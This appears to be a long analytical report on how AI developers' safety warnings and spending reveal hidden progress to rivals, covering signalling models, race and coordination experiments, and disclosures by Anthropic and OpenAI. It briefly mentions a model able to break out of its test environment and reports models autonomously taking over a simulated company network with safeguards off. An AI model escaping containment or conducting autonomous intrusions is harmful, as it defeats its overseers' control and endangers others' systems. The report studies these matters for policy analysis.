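A developer could also send its evidence to defenders privately, so that the rival sees nothing. Ding adds this option to the example with the reward of 3.25, and the developer receives the same reward whether it reports publicly or privately. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders and cut the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3, so they are worth 3.75 to the developer instead of 4.

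All the less advanced developers that report still do so publicly, because pursuit does them little harm. About a third of the advanced developers that report do so privately. In equilibrium, public warnings still come from advanced developers 60% of the time. If they became too weak as evidence of progress, the rival would stop pursuing, and advanced developers would have no reason to give up the greater benefit of a public warning. The rival now pursues after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. At that rate, an advanced developer that warns publicly expects to lose 0.25 from pursuit, exactly what it would sacrifice by reporting privately.

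With the private channel, reporting rises to about 31% among advanced developers and 33% among others, and the reduction in accident probability grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. The channel also makes subsidies safer, because as long as both kinds of report earn the same reward, raising it doesn't widen the difference between them, and pursuit can't follow more than 8% of public warnings. Nobody would use the channel if its reward fell below that for a public warning by more than an advanced developer expected to lose from pursuit.

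Ding's example also has an equilibrium in which every report is confidential. Developers avoid public warnings because they expect their rival to treat a warning as proof of progress. The accident probability then falls by 0.125 points, less than when developers use both channels but about five times as much as with public warnings alone.

All this assumes that the private channel never leaks. If the rival learned that a report existed, even without knowing its contents, it could draw much the same conclusion as from a public warning. Secrecy also has a drawback that Ding's model leaves out. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on visible progress, so hiding a finding from a rival might keep that rival from speeding up but weaken a wider agreement to slow down.

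### When reporting is compulsory

Compulsory publication removes developers' choice over which warnings to publish, which is the reason rivals discount voluntary ones. If every developer had to publish its hazard findings, 70% of warnings in the example would come from advanced developers, and the rival would accelerate after each one. When a project contained a hazard, publication would lower the accident probability by 3 percentage points, but the rival's acceleration would raise it by 4. Since 20% of projects contain a hazard, the overall accident probability would rise by 0.2 percentage points. A compulsory report that went only to defenders would do far better, because the rival would not see it and accelerate.

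The next table compares the arrangements, again with a reward of 3.25 for voluntary reports and a 2-point benefit from confidential ones. Ding gives the results for public warnings alone and for both channels together. The other results follow from the same assumptions.

| Arrangement | Hazard findings reported | Pursuit per public warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
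| Voluntary, public only | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 32% | 8% | −0.159 |
| Voluntary, confidential only | 31% | none | −0.125 |
| Compulsory, public | 100% | 100% | +0.200 |
| Compulsory, confidential | 100% | none | −0.400 |

The comparison assumes that developers run the same tests under every rule. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) question this for ordinary products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Under a voluntary rule, firms publish good news about their products and withhold bad news. Silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, since a silent firm may not have investigated. A firm can therefore look for risks knowing that it can keep bad findings to itself. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have but gives them less reason to collect any, and this loss can be large enough to make the voluntary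 rule better for society. The voluntary rule can also be better when firms pay only for harm caused by their negligence. If they must pay for all the harm their products cause, the two rules are equivalent.

A developer that fears pursuit by rivals would have a similar reason to avoid looking for hazards. In Ding's example, compulsory confidential reporting would still beat the best voluntary arrangement unless it led developers to find about 60% fewer hazards. Reduced testing could do more harm than this calculation suggests, because a developer also can't fix hazards it hasn't found. A law could require testing as well as reporting, although judging whether a company has looked hard enough is harder than checking that it has filed a report.

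A change from voluntary to compulsory publication could also reveal how selectively developers had been publishing. If warnings provoked more pursuit by rivals after the change, and the change was unrelated to technical progress, rivals had probably been discounting voluntary warnings. Ding cautions that an analyst would have to distinguish a push for capability from purely defensive steps, such as giving more security researchers access to a model. An oversight body with confidential records of all test results could compare the findings developers published with those they withheld.

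### From warnings to spending

Only a developer with a hazard can issue one of Ding's warnings, whereas any developer with enough money can spend on safety. Spending therefore leaves the rival uncertain about the hazard as well as about progress. With Ding's payoffs, the rival should accelerate if it thinks the developer is advanced with a probability of at least

(3 + 3 × probability of a hazard) / 10

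This threshold is 0.6 when the hazard is certain and falls to 0.3 when there is no hazard. So the rival needs less evidence of progress to accelerate when it thinks accelerating is less dangerous. Spending can provoke the rival more or less than a warning does, depending on what makes developers spend.

Suppose a developer's chance of spending heavily on safety depends only on whether it has a hazard. Heavy spending then raises the rival's belief in progress only because hazards are more common among advanced developers. The rival accelerates only if it comes to think a hazard is at least two-thirds likely. Because it initially thought a hazard was 20% likely, developers with a hazard would have to be at least eight times as likely to spend heavily as those without one. Ordinary safety budgets are probably weaker evidence of a hazard than that.

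Now suppose that developers spend to protect something valuable, such as a model that could be stolen, so that only their progress affects the decision to spend. The rival accelerates once it thinks the developer is at least 39% likely to be advanced. Heavy spending raises its estimate that far if advanced developers are at least 2.25 times as likely as others to spend heavily. On these numbers, securing a model against theft would provoke rivals much more easily than protecting the public from it would. These figures assume that developers do not adjust their spending to influence the rival. If advanced developers hold back to avoid attention, heavy spending becomes weaker evidence of progress.

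How far developers can hold back depends on the type of safety work. Withholding a warning leaves outsiders exposed, but cutting safeguards also exposes the developer itself. A model that can break out of its test environment may need expensive containment whether or not rivals notice. If the developer can't conceal such spending, a rival has no more reason to discount it than to discount a compulsory report. Research grants and optional outside audits are easier to forgo, so the selection in Ding's model is more likely to apply to them.

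Ding's model also doesn't let the developer vary the size of its safety budget, only speak or stay silent. An advanced developer could visibly spend only as much as an ordinary one and hide any further safety work, much as it might use a confidential channel. If it couldn't hide the further work, it might skip it and leave its model less safe. No theorem in Ding's paper covers this choice, which would depend on how quickly additional spending raised the rival's suspicions.

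The argument that unrewarded warnings reduce risk partly applies to safety spending. If a developer spends on safety only to prevent an accident that would also harm its rival, it must expect the spending to prevent more risk than any pursuit by the rival would add. But companies also spend on safety to please customers and regulators, and the resulting benefits are outside rewards in Ding's terms. Safety spending that is profitable therefore does not necessarily reduce overall risk.

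A developer may also not choose the way of communicating safety that is best for society. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* examines firms that can either disclose a product's safety directly, at a cost, or signal it indirectly. The maker of a safe product sometimes signals when disclosure would be better for society, and sometimes discloses when signaling would be better, depending on how safety affects the firm's costs. An AI developer might prefer a conspicuous safety budget to a verified test result because the budget costs the company less, even if it leaves rivals uncertain about both danger and progress.

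### Reading caution into the same spending

A rival may conclude that a heavy spender is cautious instead of strong. Rosenstock uses signalling games to examine what could make an AI company's conduct a reliable sign of good intentions. In the simplest game, a sender sees how a coin landed and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who guesses the result. Either message can come to mean heads, as long as both players use it the same way. If one message costs more to send and one result is rarer, the players do best to use the costlier message for the rarer result. Heavy safety spending could likewise get its meaning from the circumstances in which companies have spent heavily.

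Companies and their audiences do not always want the same thing, so a signal of caution also has to be hard to fake. Thomson's gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which only an agile animal can do. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, which harmless frogs can copy. A statement of ethical principles is more like the frogs' colours. The people who wrote it may be sincere, but the company's later behaviour will depend on the pressures it faces.

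Requiring a sacrifice to send a signal can deter imitators if honest senders can still bear it. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's (2018) model of repeated dealings, a player who has cheated can apologise. Cooperation survives the threat of insincere apologies if apologising requires enough sacrifice or is hard enough to fake, and more of one can make up for less of the other. The result requires that players meet often enough for past conduct to matter and that some are willing to trust an apology. The leading AI companies face one another repeatedly, but a company that expects the next model to settle the race has little reason to protect its reputation.

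A signal can also become less informative over time. Rosenstock recounts the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. If customers or officials reward a safety budget, companies can enlarge it by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work. Rivals that once learned something about a company's caution from its budget would then learn mostly how it classifies its spending. Rosenstock favours using several measures, partly because a company would find it harder to distort them all. The paper offers a way of thinking about AI companies but does not solve a model of how they compete.

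In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) explain more precisely how rewards change what an action reveals. Their agents differ in what they would do if nobody were watching and in how easily they can do more than that for show. An observer who sees only the action can't separate the two. As the rewards for a high action increase, the action reveals more about how easily each agent can exaggerate and less about what it would do unobserved.

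For a safety budget, the natural level would reflect the danger of a developer's models and its concern about accidents. The ability to spend more for show would depend partly on money and on how much delay the developer could afford. As an illustration, suppose that

spending = natural level + reward × ability to spend for show

and that the natural level and the ability vary independently and by the same amount. With a reward of 0.5, differences in ability explain 20% of the variance in spending. With a reward of 2, they explain 80%. If a comfortable lead makes extra spending cheaper, stronger rewards for safety would make budgets a better indicator of strength and a worse one of caution or danger.

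Frankel and Kartik add that showing an action to more observers can make it less informative to the existing ones. For example, if regulators already see a developer's safety budget, publishing it for investors could make it less useful to the regulators.

### Why an aggressive developer can afford to look cautious

High spending alone may not prove good intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a state that expects to gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to reassure an adversary that might otherwise attack first. The state may be aggressive, or it may be restrained and have no wish to dominate the adversary. Patell and Guest find that money spent in advance cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one.

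For example, suppose a state would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive state would gain 5 by dominating its adversary. A restrained state would sacrifice up to 10 to prevent the war, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 15, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state from pretending to be restrained would be too large for the restrained one. Sacrifices that the state must make later, whatever it does, have the same weakness.

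A similar problem arises if a developer wants its competitors to slow down. An aggressive developer may gain more than a cautious one if they do, because it would use the time to pull ahead. Competitors who saw only a large expense would have good reason to suspect that either type might have paid it.

Safety spending is a better signal of caution than money thrown away because a cautious developer values the safety itself. Suppose again that competitors' restraint is worth 10 to either developer and that the aggressive one gains another 5 by exploiting it. If the safety work is worth 8 to the cautious developer and nothing to the aggressive one, the cautious developer will pay up to 18 and the aggressive one only 15, so spending between those amounts would reveal caution. In practice, aggressive developers also want models that follow instructions, which narrows the difference. Patell and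 Guest similarly argue that research on making models follow written rules of conduct is a weak sign of restraint unless a public promise accompanies it, because developers and governments want this research anyway.

They see more promise in penalties that depend on later behaviour. A penalty or forfeited deposit for breaking a promise can deter even an aggressive state if it exceeds the 5 that the state would gain. The adversary still doesn't know which type of state it faces, but it no longer needs to know. One proposal is for a state to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its word. A developer that announced a pause could similarly leave money or chips with a third party and forfeit them if it trained a new model during the pause.

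A deposit has to match what its owner could gain by cheating, and AI may make that gain very large. A sum that would be painful to lose today could be trivial to a company or state that had pulled far ahead, and reputational penalties would no longer deter it if it didn't need anyone's goodwill. Intentions can also change. In Patell and Guest's model, if domination would be five times as bad for the adversary as war, the adversary attacks once it sees more than a 20% chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive. Companies change leaders and owners, so rivals might doubt that a developer's present caution would last.

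CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same categories of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It classed large investments in testing facilities as costs paid in advance, and investments in more interpretable models as costs a developer can partly recover later. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, the testing facilities would be weak evidence of restraint on their own. Interpretable models would be stronger evidence only if the developer could recover its costs by behaving well but not by behaving badly. CSET also warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that audiences can misread signals or see them where none was intended.

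Even sincere restraint can reveal strength. Patell and Guest propose stricter oversight of secret American weapons programmes that use AI, but acknowledge that adversaries might take the new rules as a sign that such weapons were close and speed up their own work. They see a similar risk in updating the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. They consider the risk from stricter oversight acceptable because new rules would be only weak evidence of an overwhelming advantage. But a rival AI company would need much less than evidence of such an advantage to justify moving faster. In the version of Ding's example where developers spend to protect valuable models, the rival would speed up even though it thought its competitor had probably not reached the milestone.

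## Laboratory experiments on races and shared information

The race models give different predictions of what a rival does when it learns that it is behind, and in the signalling model of Angeletos and colleagues the outcome depends on expectations. Experiments with paid volunteers can show what people do in such games. The stakes are small and most of the players are students or online recruits, so the results are better evidence for the direction of a response than for its size in the AI industry.

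### A race with a visible score

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online as rival companies. In each round, both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points per round than Safe, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

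Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A winner who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected more caution when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. In the 10% version, which they added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison but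 not in regressions that adjusted for participants' backgrounds and grouped their decisions by pair.

The other findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing these results. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their opponents. In a regression that gives each variable one average effect, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.832, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.3. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 70% of the time. In a fuller regression, where one variable's effect can depend on the others, the coefficient is 0.607 for participants who had just played Safe and were about level in the race.

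Even this result depends on the type of regression. The preregistered type gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe choices, which lowers the coefficient to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled into a high or low rate of Unsafe play, with neither player responding much to the latest round.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its sign depends on whether the regression lets the effect of a lead vary with the players' previous choices. The effect of falling behind also changes somewhat when the regression includes each participant's first choice, a rough measure of their initial inclination.

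| Effect of a lead in the regression | First choice included? | Coefficient for a one-step lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average effect | No | +0.106 | between 0.05 and 0.10 |
| One average effect | Yes | +0.065 | above 0.10 |
| Effect after both players chose Safe | No | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| Effect after both players chose Safe | Yes | −0.296 | 0.048 |

Only the last result meets the usual standard of significance. It implies that a one-step lead reduces the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only if both players have just chosen Safe. If the leader has just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so a larger lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. Participants also got ahead by choosing Unsafe, and winners chose it more often than losers did, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it.

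### What the race can show about discouragement

In a patent race, a company that learns it is well behind may quit to save the cost of research. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could not test for this, because participants could not leave the race and staying in cost them nothing. A participant who had given up on winning would still have chosen Unsafe, since it paid more each round and losers faced no setback. If trailing participants chose Unsafe more often, they may have been trying to catch up or may have given up.

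A secure leader had good reason to play Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe choice earned an extra 1.4 points but raised the winner's chance of losing more than 100 points by 10 percentage points. The game also had no shared accident that might have led both players to slow down.

Neither participant had any hidden strength to reveal, because both saw each other's choices, earnings, accumulated risk and position after every round. The results therefore apply to people who know they are behind, and don't show how they would respond to a clue that a rival was stronger than it looked.

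The copying result is more relevant to visible safety investments. A Safe choice visibly gave up speed and income, and participants were more likely to play Safe after seeing their opponent do so. That fits Amodei's hope that other companies will follow Anthropic's example. But a Safe choice in this game revealed nothing about the player's strength, so the experiment shows at most how people imitate caution when no leaked information provokes them to speed up.

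### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Both original experimenters are co-authors. The team also reran the main regression on the human data and reproduced its coefficients to within 0.002. This confirms the calculation but doesn't add a second sample of people.

The seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%, but individual people varied far more than copies of any one model did.

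A model could match the human average without responding to the race as humans did. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. For humans, the opponent's previous choice accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap in the race for 14%. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 4% and 44%. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern, with 51% for the opponent's previous choice but only 4% for the gap.

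In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than players in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that those leaders were ahead because they had often chosen Unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt gave the executive a personality.

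A model can also choose a valid action without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models, so it is unclear how far those models' choices reflect strategy. The experiment gives little reason to expect language models to reproduce the human response to falling behind.

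### Attacks with public and private information

The coordination experiments study the shared information that the race experiment assumed. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned the currency-attack model into a game for groups of students. The details here come from an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), which reports 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

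In each session, 15 students chose between a safe payment and a risky option that represented an attack. The attack paid Y points if enough students joined it and nothing otherwise. Y varied from 10 to 90, and when it was higher, the reward was larger and fewer students were needed. In most sessions, an attack needed 10 students when Y was 40 but only 5 when Y was 60. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each student saw a private number within 10 points of it.

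As in the original model, theory predicts a single attack threshold when information is private and allows many when it is public. The table compares these predictions with the average thresholds students used in the last four rounds of each condition.

| Safe payment | Private information: predicted | Private information: observed | Public information: possible thresholds | Public information: observed |
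|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 20 to 76 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 50 to 76 | 52.6 |

Students with public information quickly settled on a common threshold, usually in the lower part of the possible range. Sessions with public information varied about as much as sessions with private information. Within a session, the range of Y in which some attacks succeeded and others failed was slightly narrower with public information (2.6 points compared with 3.7). The multiple outcomes allowed by the theory therefore did not make attacks harder to predict in practice.

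Public information lowered the threshold for a successful attack by about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of one by about 3 percentage points. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that students who were unsure of both Y and one another waited for easier targets. In the sessions with public information, students' behaviour was close to the best response for someone who expected each of the others to attack with a probability of two-thirds, but Heinemann and colleagues chose that figure after seeing the data.

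This suggests that making a leading AI developer's weakness common knowledge would help rivals act together, though only slightly. But the students' public information was exact and came from the experimenters, whereas a safety budget is a much vaguer signal from a developer that has an interest in how rivals read it.

### Better private information and trust in others

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied how accurately players could see the state, a number that determined the payoff from a risky action. The state averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 50. The 202 students played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds, and taking the risky action cost 18 points. If the state was between 0 and 100, the action paid the value of the state when both partners chose it and nothing when only one did. If the state was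 above 100, the action paid even a player who acted alone.

Theory predicts that people become more hesitant to take the risky action as their signals improve. With poor signals, they rely on the average state of 50, which makes the risky action look attractive. With accurate signals, someone near the threshold can't tell whether the partner's signal is slightly higher or slightly lower, so the partner's choice is harder to guess. The students mostly became more willing to take the risky action as their signals improved, which the table shows as a lower threshold.

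| Standard deviation of signal errors | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed threshold when students also stated their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several possible | 22.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

When everyone saw the state exactly, more than 77% of the students used the most profitable threshold, 18. With errors of 1 point, they earned an average of 34.5 points a round, well above the 23.6 that theory predicted. With errors of 20 points, they earned 29.7, slightly less than the predicted 31.4.

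The students' stated beliefs help explain the difference. Students with accurate signals estimated the state well but overestimated, relative to the theory, how likely their partner was to join them. Those with poor signals underestimated it. Szkup and Trevino conclude that when people are unsure of the facts, they also become less sure of what others will do.

If rivals behave as these players did, better private estimates of a leader's strength could make them more willing to act together, whether by pushing ahead or holding back. But each group in this experiment had only two players, and coordination is easier in small groups. Repeated play with one partner doesn't alone explain the result, because random rematching with accurate signals produced similar thresholds.

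### How much weight people give public news

In Morris and Shin's 2002 model, people overreact to public news because they want to match one another. Cornand and Heinemann measured this reaction in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games with strategic complementarities* (2013). The paper's 2010 version describes 18 sessions with 288 participants in Strasbourg. The computer paired participants at random in each round and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Each person saw a private signal and a signal shared with their partner, both within 10 points of the hidden number. Each then chose a number.

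Participants lost points for being far from the hidden number and for being far from their partner's choice. A weight r set the importance of matching the partner, like w in Morris and Shin's model. Because the public and private signals were equally accurate, the equilibrium weight on the public signal was 1/(2 − r). When r was 0, participants weighted the signals equally, as theory predicts. When matching mattered, they gave the public signal more weight than the private one, but less than the equilibrium weight. Their behaviour was closer to that of people who reason only two steps, meaning that they assume their partner averages the two signals and respond to that. Such people would give the public signal a weight of ½ + r/4.

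| Importance of matching (r) | Equilibrium weight on the public signal | Weight with two steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

When r is 1, only matching matters, and the equilibrium weight in the table is the limit as r approaches 1. Participants could have matched perfectly by choosing the public signal, but they still gave some weight to their private signals, so they did not coordinate fully. Cornand and Heinemann also asked them to guess their partners' estimates of the hidden number. Participants underestimated how much the public signal revealed about those estimates, which partly explains why they gave it too little weight.

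This weaker reaction makes public news less harmful. Cornand and Heinemann show that if people reason only two steps, a more precise public signal always raises welfare in Morris and Shin's model. In the earlier example, with private signals eight times as precise as the public one and a matching weight of 0.75, two-step reasoners would put a weight of 0.19 on the public signal, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium. Their average loss would be 0.059, compared with 0.083 in equilibrium and 0.063 with no public signal. If AI companies reason this way, a misleading safety measure would distort their effort less than in equilibrium, but extra racing would still harm outsiders.

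A later experiment in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) compared a coordination game with a similar task that each person did alone. Participants bought too much information in both, but gave private information too much weight only in the coordination game, which suggests that people may rely too much on it mainly when they have to anticipate others. A company that pays for intelligence about its rivals might similarly trust its own findings too much and learn less than it should from public safety measures.

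Public signals can still have a strong effect when people use them to coordinate. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer gave players random signals that had no bearing on their payoffs, and the players often coordinated on signals that were public and prominent. Highly correlated private signals sometimes had the same effect, although in theory they should not. A safety announcement, or a leaked test score that several companies had seen, could therefore prompt rivals to act together even if it revealed nothing about the leader's strength.

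### An informed player who acts first

In the coordination experiments above, the computer supplied the information. Ziegler's experiment is closer to an AI developer's situation because a sender uses public or private signals to persuade several receivers, who then play a game with one another. Public signals were more persuasive than private ones when receivers gained from acting alike, as theory predicts. Contrary to theory, the two kinds were equally persuasive when receivers gained from acting differently. Rivals whose efforts compete might therefore pay more attention to a public announcement than the models predict.

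Ziegler's senders choose how to inform their audience, whereas a developer that spends on safety leaves rivals to work out why it did so. A direct test would let one player privately learn its strength and decide whether to pay for a visible measure before the others decide whether to attack. It could use the numbers from the earlier worked example, in which a defence costs 0.3 and only leaders with strengths from 0.3 to about 0.437 should buy it. If the measure did not change the other players' payoffs, it could affect their decisions only through what they inferred from it.

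In a comparison group, the computer would decide at random whether the leader paid, and everyone would know this, so the payment would reveal nothing about the leader's strength. If rivals with similar private signals attacked more often after a leader chose to pay than after the computer made an equal payment, the leaked information would have caused the extra attacks. If they attacked less often, it would have deterred them. Any reaction to the random payments would show that rivals were responding to the spending itself, perhaps by using it as a cue to coordinate. Asking rivals to estimate the leader's strength before and after the payment would measure the leak directly.

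The same design could test whether a revealed lead discourages followers. The experimenters would assign hidden head starts at random, so a player's lead would no longer depend on earlier Unsafe choices. Players would pay for each round and could quit to save money. In some races, the leader's payment would also reduce the risk of losing the prize, and stronger leaders would face a larger risk. Rivals would then have to judge whether a payment was meant to impress them or to prevent an accident, as AI companies must. Varying the accuracy of rivals' private signals would show whether well-informed players learn less from the payment, as Bayes' rule implies.

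## What AI developers' safety investments have revealed

Unlike the volunteers in the laboratory races, who saw each other's exact positions, AI companies see one another's budgets, policies, safeguards and delays. They usually also see test results and interviews, which reveal a competitor's strength more directly. An analyst studying a real case therefore has to work out what the safety measure revealed beyond what the developer announced outright.

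Some safety measures should track a developer's hidden strength more closely than others. Nobody has quantified the relationship, so the judgments in the table are based on what usually leads a developer to take each measure.

| Visible investment | Usual reasons for it | Expected link to hidden strength |
|---|---|---|
| General budget and staffing | Company size, values and customers' demands | Weak |
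| Published safety framework | Law and industry custom | Weak |
| Safeguards for one model | Test results for that model | Strong until release, then weaker because rivals can test the model |
| Declared capability threshold | Test results or forecasts that meet a published definition | Strong, though a cautious developer may declare early |
| Restricted release | A model that seems too dangerous to sell widely | Strong |

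### Budgets and staffing

Developers publish few figures on their safety investments. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one resource for one week. It is also better evidence of the company's priorities than of its strength, because a developer that devotes 6% of 100 units of computing power to safety uses as much as one that devotes 12% of 50.

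In the same analysis, Anthropic put AI-driven research and development at about 12% of that computing power. A rival would probably learn more from the 12% than from the 6%, since the 12% indicates how much research Anthropic already hands over to its models. But Anthropic published the 12% figure outright, so it is not part of the leak.

Anthropic disclosed far more about its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, along with $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power. These company-wide totals do not separate safety from capability work. A rival trying to judge the scale of Anthropic's future training runs would learn more from the computing commitments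 than from any safety budget.

Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations for Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Together, these come to about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter, and the credits probably cost the company less than their face value. Any developer with that revenue could afford the programme, whatever the strength of its unreleased models.

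Staffing changes are just as ambiguous. A company may move researchers from capability work to safety because a new model alarmed them, or because AI now does much of their old work.

Commitments a company made before it built a model can't reveal that model's strength, but they affect how rivals interpret later safety measures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, describes a company that must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. A rival that took these arrangements seriously would attribute much of Anthropic's safety spending to caution.

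Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was more sceptical. He thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also concluded that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. A rival that agreed with him in October would have been more surprised when Amodei announced the six-week delay in November, and would have had more reason to ask what had changed inside the company.

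### Published policies and disclosure laws

A published safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Where the law covers every serious competitor, publishing a framework shows only that a company is large enough to be required to do so.

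Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An incident report could reveal much more than a framework does, because some accidents can happen only with a very capable model. In California, the reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests, so rivals should not see them unless the details leak or the incident is already public.

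Even a long safety report can give rivals little information beyond its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence that readers saw only in summary, including its own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models.

### Safeguards for a single model

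Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic first used the policy's third level, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with the Claude 4 family, released in May 2025, according to a Contrary Research profile of the company. ASL-3 adds security around model weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 but not to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

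In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed a dangerous threshold, but could no longer rule it out. A rival that saw only the new safeguards might have concluded that the model had crossed it. Anthropic released the model at the same time as the safeguards, so competitors could test most of its abilities themselves. The safeguards were therefore mainly useful for inferring something about the model's successors, because a developer that can't rule out a danger in its current model probably expects the next one to be closer to it.

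OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra revealed even more directly what the model itself can do. Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in 2025, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then supplied direct evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute took the result as support for OpenAI's rating.

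Rivals could not easily have learned this by buying access. Mosk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted high-risk cyber work in their public models earlier in 2026 and offered less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. Such restrictions also limit what competitors can measure, which makes ratings and government tests more informative to them.

OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards on a Critical model both during development and before release. Safeguards for a single model should reveal the most during development, because an outsider who noticed much tighter security at a company could suspect that it was developing such a model before any rating or test result appeared.

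### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software and that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to large American organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations at the launch and roughly 150 more in June.

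The restriction alone would have given rivals good reason to suspect a large advance, but Anthropic published summaries of the model's test scores at the same time, and government evaluators soon measured the model's lead. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the UK institute's expert-level hacking exercises, and that no model could solve any of them a year earlier. It completed an average of 22 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

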